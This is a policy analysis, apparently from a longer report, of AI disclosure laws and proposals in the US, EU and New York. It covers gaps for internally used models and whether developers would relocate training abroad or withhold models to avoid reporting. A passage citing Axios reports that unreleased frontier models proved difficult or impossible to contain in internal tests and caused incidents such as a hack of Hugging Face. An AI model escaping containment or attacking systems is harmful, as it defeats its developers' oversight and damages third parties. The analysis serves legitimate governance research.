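The bill would cover companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". That wording may not be enough to apply the bill abroad, because American courts presume that a federal statute doesn't apply there unless Congress clearly says so. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce isn't clear enough. A California company that rents servers in Japan would still be covered, because it does business in the United States. A Japanese subsidiary that trained a model in Japan and used it only there would have a better argument that the bill doesn't apply.

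The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does in effect. Because the requirement applies at release, it would do little about a model that stays inside the company.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes further on this point. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

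The White House has a voluntary agreement instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits. The agreement included no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, settled some dates with the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

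By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

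Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". Its one advantage when a developer trains abroad is that a company-wide promise doesn't depend on where the servers are. The rules on security incidents are less clear. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reported that the White House made incident reports mandatory for all AI companies on 9 October but had not specified any penalties.

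So in early December 2026 the binding laws are California's and the EU's, and New York's will join them on New Year's Day.

### Three gaps for internal systems

Kwon and Casper, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how these laws, as they stood in January 2026, treat a model that a company uses but doesn't release. Such a model can be more dangerous than the public version because developers often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They may also give it access that customers don't get, letting it read private code, change other software or start training runs.

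The first gap is unclear scope. The state laws cover a model that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word. Thirty researchers might use a model all day, or three thousand employees might each use it once a week, and a company could argue that neither is extensive. An earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, has a clearer gap. Its penalties apply only when a developer releases a system, however dangerous the system is before release.

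Another gap arises because an assessment covers a model at one moment, but the model keeps changing. A product with customers needs stable versions, whereas a company can change an internal model whenever it likes. If it does so every week, a summary every three months covers about 13 versions. The EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer judges what counts as material. The July FRONTIER Act would have the regulator define a "substantial modification", but the bill's definition refers to changes in how a developer deploys a model, and deploying means making it available to outsiders, so a company could greatly improve a model for its own staff without making a substantial modification.

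The regulator also lacks information. This is probably the most serious of the three gaps, because better drafting could partly close the other two. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it and competitors look for weaknesses. Officials get none of these signals about a model used only inside the company. The 2025 federal proposal would let them demand code, data and even weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. California and New York get summaries written by the developer, without the underlying test results or an independent check. California does protect some employees who report dangers, so officials there might hear from someone other than management.

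Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where companies send the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing. Internal AI use is closer to the Boston company's first trial in Melbourne, which needed no IND. The difference is that an AI developer can be almost as hard to observe in San Francisco as a drug company is in Melbourne.

### One company under each law

Suppose a company with headquarters in San Francisco has annual revenue of $1 billion and has spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years. It uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in a rented data centre in Japan. From 1 February 2027, only its staff in San Francisco and Tokyo use the model. On 1 February 2028, the company starts selling a smaller model derived from it to customers across the United States and Europe.

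Under California's law, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services about four confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments during the year, plus a report within 15 days of any critical incident. The safety framework it publishes must also cover the large model. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the large model, because no third party has received the model.

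California's requirements at the sale depend on how the company made the smaller model. The computing counted toward the threshold includes the original training run and any later changes to the same model. If the company cut the large model down and retrained what was left with another 10²⁵ operations, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁶, and the company probably has to publish a transparency report by the day of the sale. If it instead trained a new, smaller model on the large one's answers, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the new model falls below the threshold and needs no report, even though most of its abilities would come from a model its customers had never heard of. Officials might try to count the computing that produced the answers, but the definition doesn't mention it.

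New York would probably receive nothing from the company during the first year, because the company developed the model in Japan and uses it in Japan and California. If it opened a New York office and gave the staff there access, it might have to register, send quarterly summaries and report incidents within 72 hours. Once it starts selling the cut-down version to New Yorkers, the law applies to the company, because that version is a frontier model. Selling the distilled version doesn't bring the company under the law, although it would have under the law Hochul first signed if the computing had cost more than $5 million.

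The EU would also receive nothing at first, since nobody in the Union buys or uses the large model. The sale would then require much more disclosure. The company must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data, as it must for any general-purpose model. As adopted, the AI Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Even the distilled model exceeds that. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold, which probably means before the launch. Under the Code, it would also submit a full Model Report.

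The company has to explain in that paperwork how it trained the smaller model, so European officials could well learn of the larger one about a year after the staff in San Francisco and Tokyo started using it. If the company sold only to Americans, those officials might never find out.

If the federal proposals were already in force, the July FRONTIER Act would require the company to register before it trained the model and to send the Commerce Department a summary every three months. The company would be too small for the six-monthly outside assessments, which start at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The MONITOR Act would apply only at the sale, and only if the smaller model counted as advanced enough to need a licence.

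Only the SAFE draft would have an outsider test the large model before the staff began to use it, assuming that the final law covered a model trained in Japan. But it would take effect too late in this case. Even if Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, five months after the smaller model went on sale.

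## Would disclosure rules push AI training or internal use abroad?

The San Francisco company that trained its model in Japan still owed California about four summaries a year. It had moved only the training run, and California's law applies wherever the chips are. It could also have moved the finished model, its internal use of the model, its staff, or the whole company. These moves differ enormously in cost, and the cheaper ones would let the company avoid very little disclosure.

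### Five things a developer could move

| What moves | Main cost | Rules the move can escape |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Renting foreign chips and sending the data there | Rules about acts of training inside one country |
| The stored model | Almost nothing to copy, but more risk of theft | Rules that depend on where a model operates, perhaps including New York's |
| Internal use | Keeping the model from staff at home | The EU's rules on a company's own use, and perhaps New York's |
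| The staff | Pay, visas and resignations | Few, unless internal use moves with them |
| The company | Tax, legal work and a new headquarters | Rules that depend on where a company is based, if it also leaves its home market |

Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would be a two-terabyte file. That fits on a hard drive, and a connection running at 10 gigabits a second would send it from San Francisco to Tokyo in about 27 minutes. The main drawback is security, since each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

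A government can also forbid the transfer. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Framework. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, it restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models (those whose weights are kept private), with exemptions for 18 countries. It would also have required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The Trump administration scrapped the framework later that year.

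A research team is harder to move abroad than a model. AI companies pay San Francisco salaries and rents when they could hire more cheaply almost anywhere else, which suggests that they expect trouble replacing or relocating their staff. Moving internal use abroad would mean moving those people too. A developer could instead keep a model on Japanese servers and let only its Tokyo office log in, but then most of its researchers couldn't use the model, and supporting their work is the main reason to have it.

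Setting up a parent company in another country is mostly legal and accounting work, but if the staff and customers stay in California, the state still has good grounds to regulate the business. To escape completely, a developer would have to move nearly everything at once and stop selling at home.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

A different kind of rule, American export controls, has already pushed some AI training abroad. The controls keep the most powerful Nvidia chips out of China, and in April 2025 the Trump administration also moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report, describes a steady increase in offshore training after that. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across South-East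 Asia, usually at sites leased from non-Chinese owners. This was legal at the time.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect, and it kept its training at home. This is only one company, but its choice is consistent with chips being the reason for the move.

The companies moved very little besides the computing. Their headquarters, home customers and, apparently, most of their engineers stayed in China. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres. Chinese rules bar the companies from taking private data out of the country, so a model customised on a Chinese client's own records has to be trained in China.

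Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that the American controls restricted shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. The US government has been trying to close that gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would let the government restrict the use of controlled chips over the internet, but it was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

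On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that puts much more scrutiny on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule takes effect after 90 days and will require sellers to get licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

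The rule was already affecting companies before it came into force. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three companies are redirecting part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips, and that Tencent may move up to half of its spending on Nvidia hardware and rentals. Z.AI, a smaller developer, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, another smaller developer, warned that without overseas computing the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

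So a training run can move abroad within months if the reason is good enough. Drug companies moved much more slowly, taking about a decade to shift a third of their first human tests abroad in the Rochester data. But the Chinese developers went abroad for chips they badly needed and couldn't buy at home. An American developer trying to avoid a disclosure rule already has chips. Moving would give it some secrecy and less paperwork, but unlike Alibaba, it would still be an American company.

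### A model trained outside Britain

The place of training mattered a great deal in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a British copyright case, although nobody showed that the developer had chosen it for legal reasons. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused the London company Stability AI of scraping millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. British copyright law covers copying that takes place in Britain. In late 2023, Stability asked the High Court to throw out the claims. The court refused, partly because documents exchanged before trial might clarify where the training had happened, according to the law firm Sidley.

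It didn't help Getty, which withdrew its training claim during the 2025 trial and admitted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures is illegal in Britain. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, concluded that a British court may not consider such claims when a developer trains elsewhere.

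Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Like a market rule, this claim depends on where the model arrives, not where the developer made it. The High Court rejected it on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). According to Hogan Lovells, the judge accepted that a download can count as an import but held that the model was not an infringing copy because it had never contained the pictures. Getty won only a very limited trade mark claim. Its appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

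The product claim failed because of how the statute defines a copy. A disclosure law can avoid that problem by requiring a seller to explain how it trained a model, whatever the finished file contains. The failed training claim is more worrying for disclosure. Getty spent more than two years in court and still couldn't prove where a company based in London had trained its best-known product. A regulator whose powers depended on the place of training might have the same difficulty.

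Google did consider copyright when it chose where to scan books for Google Books. It scanned them in the United States, where it could argue fair use, and then showed snippets to readers in Europe. Lancieri, writing with Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, calls this "product development location arbitrage". They think the EU's AI Act leaves room for something similar. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the Union, so a developer worried about copyright has a reason to train elsewhere. It would still have to tell European officials about the model when it sold it in Europe, so avoiding EU copyright law wouldn't exempt it from disclosure.

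### Threats to leave and products held back

AI developers have talked about leaving over regulation far more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's draft AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California AI bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill but signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later, and OpenAI stayed in San Francisco.

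It would be too quick to conclude that such threats are empty. Lancieri and his co-authors credit the 2024 veto to pressure from technology companies, which had pointed to the international race in AI. If a government gives way, nobody learns whether the company meant it. And Elon Musk did move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas after objecting in 2024 to a state law about schools. (A developer that tried the same thing to get away from SB 53 might be disappointed, since the law names no place and Texas is full of people with customers in California.)

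Companies have more often kept a product out of a market than moved their research abroad. Apple and Meta both decided in 2024 not to release new AI products in Europe, and Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Europeans went without the products, but neither company moved a laboratory.

Apple objected to the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms, and Meta's dispute was largely about privacy law, so disclosure was not the main complaint in either case. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, less than a year after it said it would hold them back. The delay looks more like bargaining or slow legal work than withdrawal. Some withdrawals last, though. Google and Meta left China because they didn't want to meet its government's demands, and both have pulled services from other countries over rules on content.

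Companies that withhold a product show that they will give up sales in a large, rich market, at least for a while, when they dislike its rules enough. But lawmakers can learn almost nothing from this about whether a disclosure rule sends research abroad.

### Regulation as a game

Lancieri and his co-authors describe regulation as a game in which a government and a company take turns. The government first regulates conduct inside its borders, because that is easy to police. The company then decides whether to comply, evade (their term for regulatory arbitrage), or withdraw from the market. If it evades, the government can tolerate this or extend the rule to conduct abroad.

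Digital products make the second move easier. A car has to pass through a port, where officials can seize it, but a company can serve software from anywhere. The third move counters this. American and European competition authorities used to punish only price-fixing agreements made at home, but now they also pursue foreign agreements that raise domestic prices. When a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress responded with the 2018 CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data to investigators who have a warrant, wherever the server is.

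The paper argues that evasion "seems to be a relatively rare scenario", partly because companies can anticipate the third move. It supports this with examples rather than a count, so the claim is a judgement about how companies behave, though the record on AI so far fits it.

The chip dispute followed the same sequence. Washington first restricted sales to China. Liu (2026) explains in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms already couldn't buy the best chips freely. Developers therefore rented them from non-Chinese owners instead, and Washington then restricted the rentals.

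Training abroad began to grow in April 2025, and the Commerce Department's new chip rule takes effect in the middle of February 2027, about 22 months later. A developer thinking of moving could use that as a first guess at how long a loophole lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a move costs $200 million and saves $100 million a year, so the company needs two years to get its money back. If the government closes the loophole after 22 months, the company has saved $183 million and is $17 million worse off than if it had stayed. A loophole in a disclosure law might last longer, because the Commerce Department could issue its chip rule without waiting for Congress.

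Some other governments want the business. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light rules, and gained jobs and exports while other EU countries bore much of the cost. A country eager for data centres could promise American developers that they won't have to disclose what they are training. But in their summary of the argument for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the United States as the place where companies might move to escape stricter rules elsewhere. Developers who went abroad to avoid a US disclosure duty would be leaving the country that foreign developers were expected to move to.

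The game leaves out an AI developer's option to sell a model to no one and still get a great deal of use out of it. In the game, a company that withdraws from a market simply gives up whatever it would have earned there.

### Does the move pay?

Under the earlier condition, a company moves when *S* > *M* + *q* × *p* × *L*. For a disclosure rule, *S* is the value of the work, delay and exposure that the company really avoids by moving, and *M* is the cost of the move. The other terms cover the risk of punishment at home, where *q* is the chance that the company will want to sell there, *p* is the chance that the home government then punishes it for failing to disclose, and *L* is the cost of that punishment.

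A San Francisco company that moves only its training run does not reduce its compliance burden in California, so *S* is zero and the company should stay even if *M* is tiny.

Now suppose, with invented figures, that the company moves altogether. Disclosure takes 50 employees who cost $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. Of that, $5 million goes to confidential summaries about internal use and $15 million to reports due when a model goes on sale. Relocating 1,000 staff costs $200,000 each, or $200 million. The company still wants to sell in the United States and will file the reports when it does, so *p* is about zero. It therefore saves only the $5 million a year spent on summaries, or $25 million over five years. The move pays only if keeping its internal models from officials is worth another $175 million.

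If the company moves and then sells at home without disclosing anything, it saves the full $100 million over five years. But if it has American sales of $600 million a year and a 50% chance of losing a year of them, the expected cost is $200 million + 0.5 × $600 million = $500 million, five times the saving.

The limited real figures available point the same way. The top fine for withholding quarterly summaries under the July FRONTIER Act is $365 million a year. A developer should pay roughly no more than that to escape the duty, because it could stay at home and pay the fine instead, although open defiance would probably bring other trouble. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% to $7.6 billion in the three months to September 2026, an increase that *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) attributes to AI infrastructure. At that rate, the maximum annual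 fine would cover between four and five days of Alibaba's capital spending.

### Why a developer might go anyway

Staff time may be the smallest part of *S*. A summary of internal risks could reveal that a company has a model much better than anything on the market, and rivals would pay a lot to know that. California's law keeps the summaries confidential, but officials could leak them or hackers could steal them from government offices. A developer might also worry less about rivals than about officials, who could react to an alarming summary by demanding that the developer stop. Estimates of compliance costs would not include that fear.

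The public reports are a weaker reason to move abroad, because companies that publish system cards already disclose much of the same information voluntarily.

A one-month delay could cost the company in the example more than a year of paperwork. If it earns $300 million a year from a new model, the delay costs it $25 million. Delaying internal use could cost even more, since developers may use a new model to help build its successor. A developer that had a new model every six months, but had to wait three months before its staff could use each one, would lose half of every cycle unless it could do other useful work in the meantime. The Rochester drug companies also seem to have responded more to delays that built up over the years than to the duty to file.

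The laws in force require developers to report, but not to wait for permission. The SAFE AI draft, which includes government tests before internal use, would give developers a much stronger reason to leave than SB 53 does. People who warn that "regulation" will drive AI abroad often don't say which kind of rule they mean, and I think that explains much of the disagreement. Some delay is also tolerable, since an Anthropic spokesperson has pointed to the company's decision to postpone a recent model's training in order to improve security.

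Renting abroad is also getting easier. Companies built large numbers of data centres in Singapore and Malaysia to meet Chinese demand, and many have high-end Nvidia chips. If the new American rule drives out the Chinese customers, the owners may have spare capacity and could offer American developers a good price.

Work can also shift abroad without any company relocating. Most of the growth in Chinese drug trials came from Chinese companies, and AI development could shift in the same way if a disclosure rule slowed American developers while foreign ones caught up. Applying the rule to all AI sold in the United States would reduce this risk in the American market, because foreign developers selling there would have to meet the same requirements. It would not reduce the risk in other markets, such as Brazil.

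### Why most of the business would stay

A developer that left the United States to keep secrets from the government would still depend on that government to license its chip supplies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, but the US Commerce Department decides which foreign data centres may have the best ones. It recently changed those decisions at short notice. Moonshot has warned that losing access could double the time between models, which would be a greater burden than any disclosure form.

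Security is another reason not to move training or internal use abroad. A company with a very valuable model wants few copies of it, all in buildings the company controls, and a rented data center in another country is a poor place to keep one.

Giving up American sales to avoid describing a model would also make little sense for a company that had spent billions building it. Apple and Meta could hold a product back from Europe, a secondary market for them, because they could still sell it in the United States and elsewhere. An American developer that refused to sell at home would lose its best market.

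The evidence suggests that a duty to report wouldn't push whole companies abroad and would have little effect on where training runs happen. Some runs will go overseas for cheap power or spare chips, so counting foreign data centres would overstate how much training moved to avoid regulation. I'm less confident that the same is true of a law that made developers wait.

### Staying home and releasing nothing

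If a report is due at release, a company can avoid it more cheaply by not releasing the model than by moving abroad.

Suppose the same invented company expects to earn $300 million a year from selling its large model, but could instead use it to train a smaller model and sell that for $250 million a year. Keeping the large model for internal use would then cost $50 million a year, or $250 million over five years. That is half the expected cost of moving abroad and then selling at home without disclosing anything, and no staff would have to leave San Francisco. As in the earlier example, the distilled model needs no transparency report if it stays under California's computing threshold. The company would still have to value secrecy fairly highly, because avoiding the paperwork alone isn't worth $50 million a year, and it would still owe the state its confidential summaries.

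Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back its best model, because customers may leave if a rival releases its own best. The leading developer can still do so as long as its second-best model is better than anything its rivals sell.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use, for reasons unrelated to disclosure. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Researchers have found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some staff think the companies should stop training new ones.

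So the debate shows that insiders regard internal-only use as a practical option, but it isn't evidence that disclosure rules push companies towards it. Internal-only use wouldn't be practical if companies could earn money from a model only by selling it. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

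Models can also cause harm before they are released. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

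Some of the people Mills spoke to would like the most capable models to stay inside the top companies, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science or mathematics. Under a disclosure law, if customers can put their own questions to such a model, the company has probably made it available to third parties and owes a public report. If the company's own staff run the model and sell only the answers, the company can fairly argue that it hasn't released anything. In that second case, California would get public reports on the company's weaker models and a confidential summary, written by the company, about its strongest one.

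## What would stop AI developers from moving abroad to avoid disclosure?

An AI developer that wants to hide a model from officials can train it abroad, let only its foreign staff use it, or keep it inside the company and never release it. Drug regulators have decades of practice with research that crosses borders, but a developer can keep a model internal without moving anything abroad. Several of the proposed remedies help officials track what a company does abroad but are poor ways to find out what it does at home.

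### Conditions on sale

The FDA can refuse foreign trial results that fall short of its standards or that it can't check. A government could offer AI developers a similar bargain, under which they may train where they like but must account for it if they want to sell. An AI version of the foreign-data rule might read like this:

1. Before training a frontier model, the developer registers the training run, wherever the chips are.
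2. Before selling a model, it reports where and how it trained the model, and which of its other models helped to make it.
3. It reports how its own staff used all of those models before the sale, what tests it ran and what went wrong.
4. It keeps the underlying records and lets inspectors check them, on site if necessary. If a data centre or a foreign government turns the inspectors away, the developer can't sell the model.
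5. It hands over bad results even if the regulator has already refused the model.

The first condition is based on the EU's practice of disregarding newer foreign drug trials that the sponsor didn't register in advance. The last follows the FDA's practice of examining data it won't accept as evidence.

The second condition matters most. Suppose, using invented figures, that hiding a powerful internal model is worth $100 million to a company, and that there is a 20% chance it will ever sell that model. If it does, there is a 50% chance that inspectors discover what it hid and the company loses a year of American sales, worth $600 million. The expected loss from hiding the model is 0.2 × 0.5 × 600 = $60 million, which is less than the $100 million gain, so the company hides it. Now suppose the rule also covers any model that helped to make the one on sale. The chance that the company sells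 a model its hidden one helped to make might be 90%, which raises the expected loss to $270 million, so the company reports the model. Most drugs that fail abroad never come before the FDA, but an AI model that a company keeps internal may well help to make a model it sells.

Kwon and Casper list a stronger version as an option, in which a government could bar a company from releasing any model until it showed that its internal use complied with the rules. They also mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do.

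All of this fails if the company never sells anything. A developer could, for example, fund itself by using a model to trade on the financial markets, and the regulator would have no product to refuse. A foreign developer that gives its model away online has no sales to lose either. And without advance registration, officials would learn about an internal model only when a model developed from it went on sale, which took a year in the earlier example of the San Francisco company.

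How the law defines a sale also matters. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it didn't break the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree on better wording until 1979. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells only the answers could similarly argue that it hasn't "released" the model.

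A regulator that can refuse a model has something close to a licensing power, and people disagree about whether it should. Senators negotiating a federal bill wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, Stan reported in September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already attacked the White House's unpublished review process as a "de facto licensing regime", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

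### Duties that follow the company

A law can instead apply to the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, includes a sample rule that covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. The test does not depend on where the chips are or whether the company has released a model.

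The paper contrasts AI with medicines, which is a problem for anyone who wants to model AI rules on the FDA. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, which makes sense because what a company does after making a drug seldom makes that drug more dangerous. A bank's products can quickly become dangerous if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks. Some of the risks they list, such as theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee, aren't properties of any model.

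A company-based duty would also cover the distilled model from the earlier example, which was exempt from California's transparency report because its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in *any* model it is training, storing or deploying. It could also have to report big decisions between those reports. Officials would no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Regular reporting would also avoid the problem with a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, which gives the developer a reason not to look.

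A company might try to avoid disclosure by splitting its spending between related firms. If it spends $1.5 billion a year, it could put $800 million through a Japanese subsidiary and $700 million through its American parent, so that neither passes the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one. Banking regulators, for instance, look at who controls a company. Under a similar test, the parent and subsidiary would count as one company spending $1.5 billion. The split would also be easy to spot, because there were only five to ten American companies at the frontier when they wrote.

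A parent company that became foreign would be harder to deal with. American law could still cover its American offices and sales, but a parent in Singapore might hold the records and decline to send them, as the Wuhan laboratory declined to send NIH its notebooks. Congress would also have to state clearly that the duty to disclose covers conduct abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending test could miss dangerous models from smaller developers, and they don't have a very good answer to that.

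In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), details how such a scheme could work. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its safety standards and examinations apply to these developers' models regardless of who uses them or "where they are being used".

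Each developer would file a confidential quarterly report on how far AI has automated its research. The report should give figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI systems working on their own and the share of those systems' output that a person examines. If AI agents make 10,000 changes to the company's code in a week and engineers review 500, the share examined is 5%. A developer whose automation changed materially between reports would have four business days to tell the government.

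ARI singles out research because AI that speeds up research can also speed up every other danger, possibly faster than officials can revise their standards. Research is also the use a company is most likely to keep to itself. A quarterly report on research use would cover the San Francisco company's large model from its first months of internal use, whether or not the company sold it.

Securities law already places disclosure duties on companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require a section on AI in companies' annual reports and prompt notice of AI incidents. It also proposes reversing changes from 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting. Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) reports that as of May 2026 the SEC had no disclosure rules specific to AI, though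 its general ban on misleading investors still applied. A company that wants American investors would struggle to escape such duties by moving its servers. But securities disclosure is based on what matters to investors, who might see a dangerous internal model mainly as good news.

### Following the chips

Conditions on sale and company-based duties both rely heavily on what the developer reports. If it leaves a training run in Japan out of its report, an inspector in San Francisco may have nothing to check the report against. But the cloud company that owns the data centre knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. If one customer rents 100,000 chips for 12 days, enough for 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed earlier, the cloud company could tell the regulator, who could check whether the customer had reported a training run.

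Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the general case for using computing power in this way. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect and count than software, governments can withhold chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. They also warned of risks to privacy and of giving too much power to whoever controls the chips.

Reports from cloud companies have gaps. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud company to report it. One that rents from several companies might stay below each one's reporting threshold, so a single office would have to add up the figures. Cloud companies also usually see that the chips are in use, but not what they are being used for.

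The same records could help with internal use, though. Kwon and Casper suggest counting the computing used to run a model as one way to define "extensively", which California leaves undefined. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a company running an internal model on 10,000 chips at full speed would cross it in about 12 days. Such a threshold is harder to dispute than "extensively", but it could cover a harmless model that summarises meetings all day and miss a dangerous one that runs for an afternoon.

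American officials can make a Malaysian data centre report its customers as a condition of getting American chips, because the Commerce Department licenses many of those exports, but they can't simply order it to report. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 partly took this approach. According to Rhodium Group, most buyers outside the eighteen exempt countries faced caps and conditions, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost no chips. Companies would also have had to report regularly on where they placed advanced chips and closed models.

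The framework's rule that big American cloud companies keep at least half of their computing in the United States was a weak way to keep any particular training run there. A cloud company with a million chips could have put 500,000 of them abroad, five times as many as the run above needs. Japan was one of the exempt countries, so the San Francisco company could have trained there. The rule would have kept most American computing in the country, but a developer trying to avoid disclosure needs only a small part of it.

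The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework, including the half-at-home rule and the limits on exporting closed models. The remaining controls cover advanced chips and include the interim rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. These rules are meant to keep computing power from China, not to stop an American developer from renting chips in Osaka. The Commerce Department could add a duty to report large training runs to its export licences, which would extend disclosure abroad without waiting for other governments. This would work only while the best chips remain American, and each new condition gives foreign buyers another reason to look for a different supplier.

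### Agreements between governments

If every country with enough chips had the same disclosure rules, a developer would gain nothing by moving. To get closer to this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for having adequate oversight of AI. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that failed, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal borrows from civil aviation and shipping, where international bodies set standards and national governments apply them to companies.

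Such a scheme should work well against a small country that hopes to attract developers by not requiring disclosure, because its data centres need imported chips and its customers are mostly abroad. It would work much less well against the United States or China, since few governments would stop buying American software because the United States had failed an inspection. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a company in an uncertified country had used AI to design a product such as a pump.

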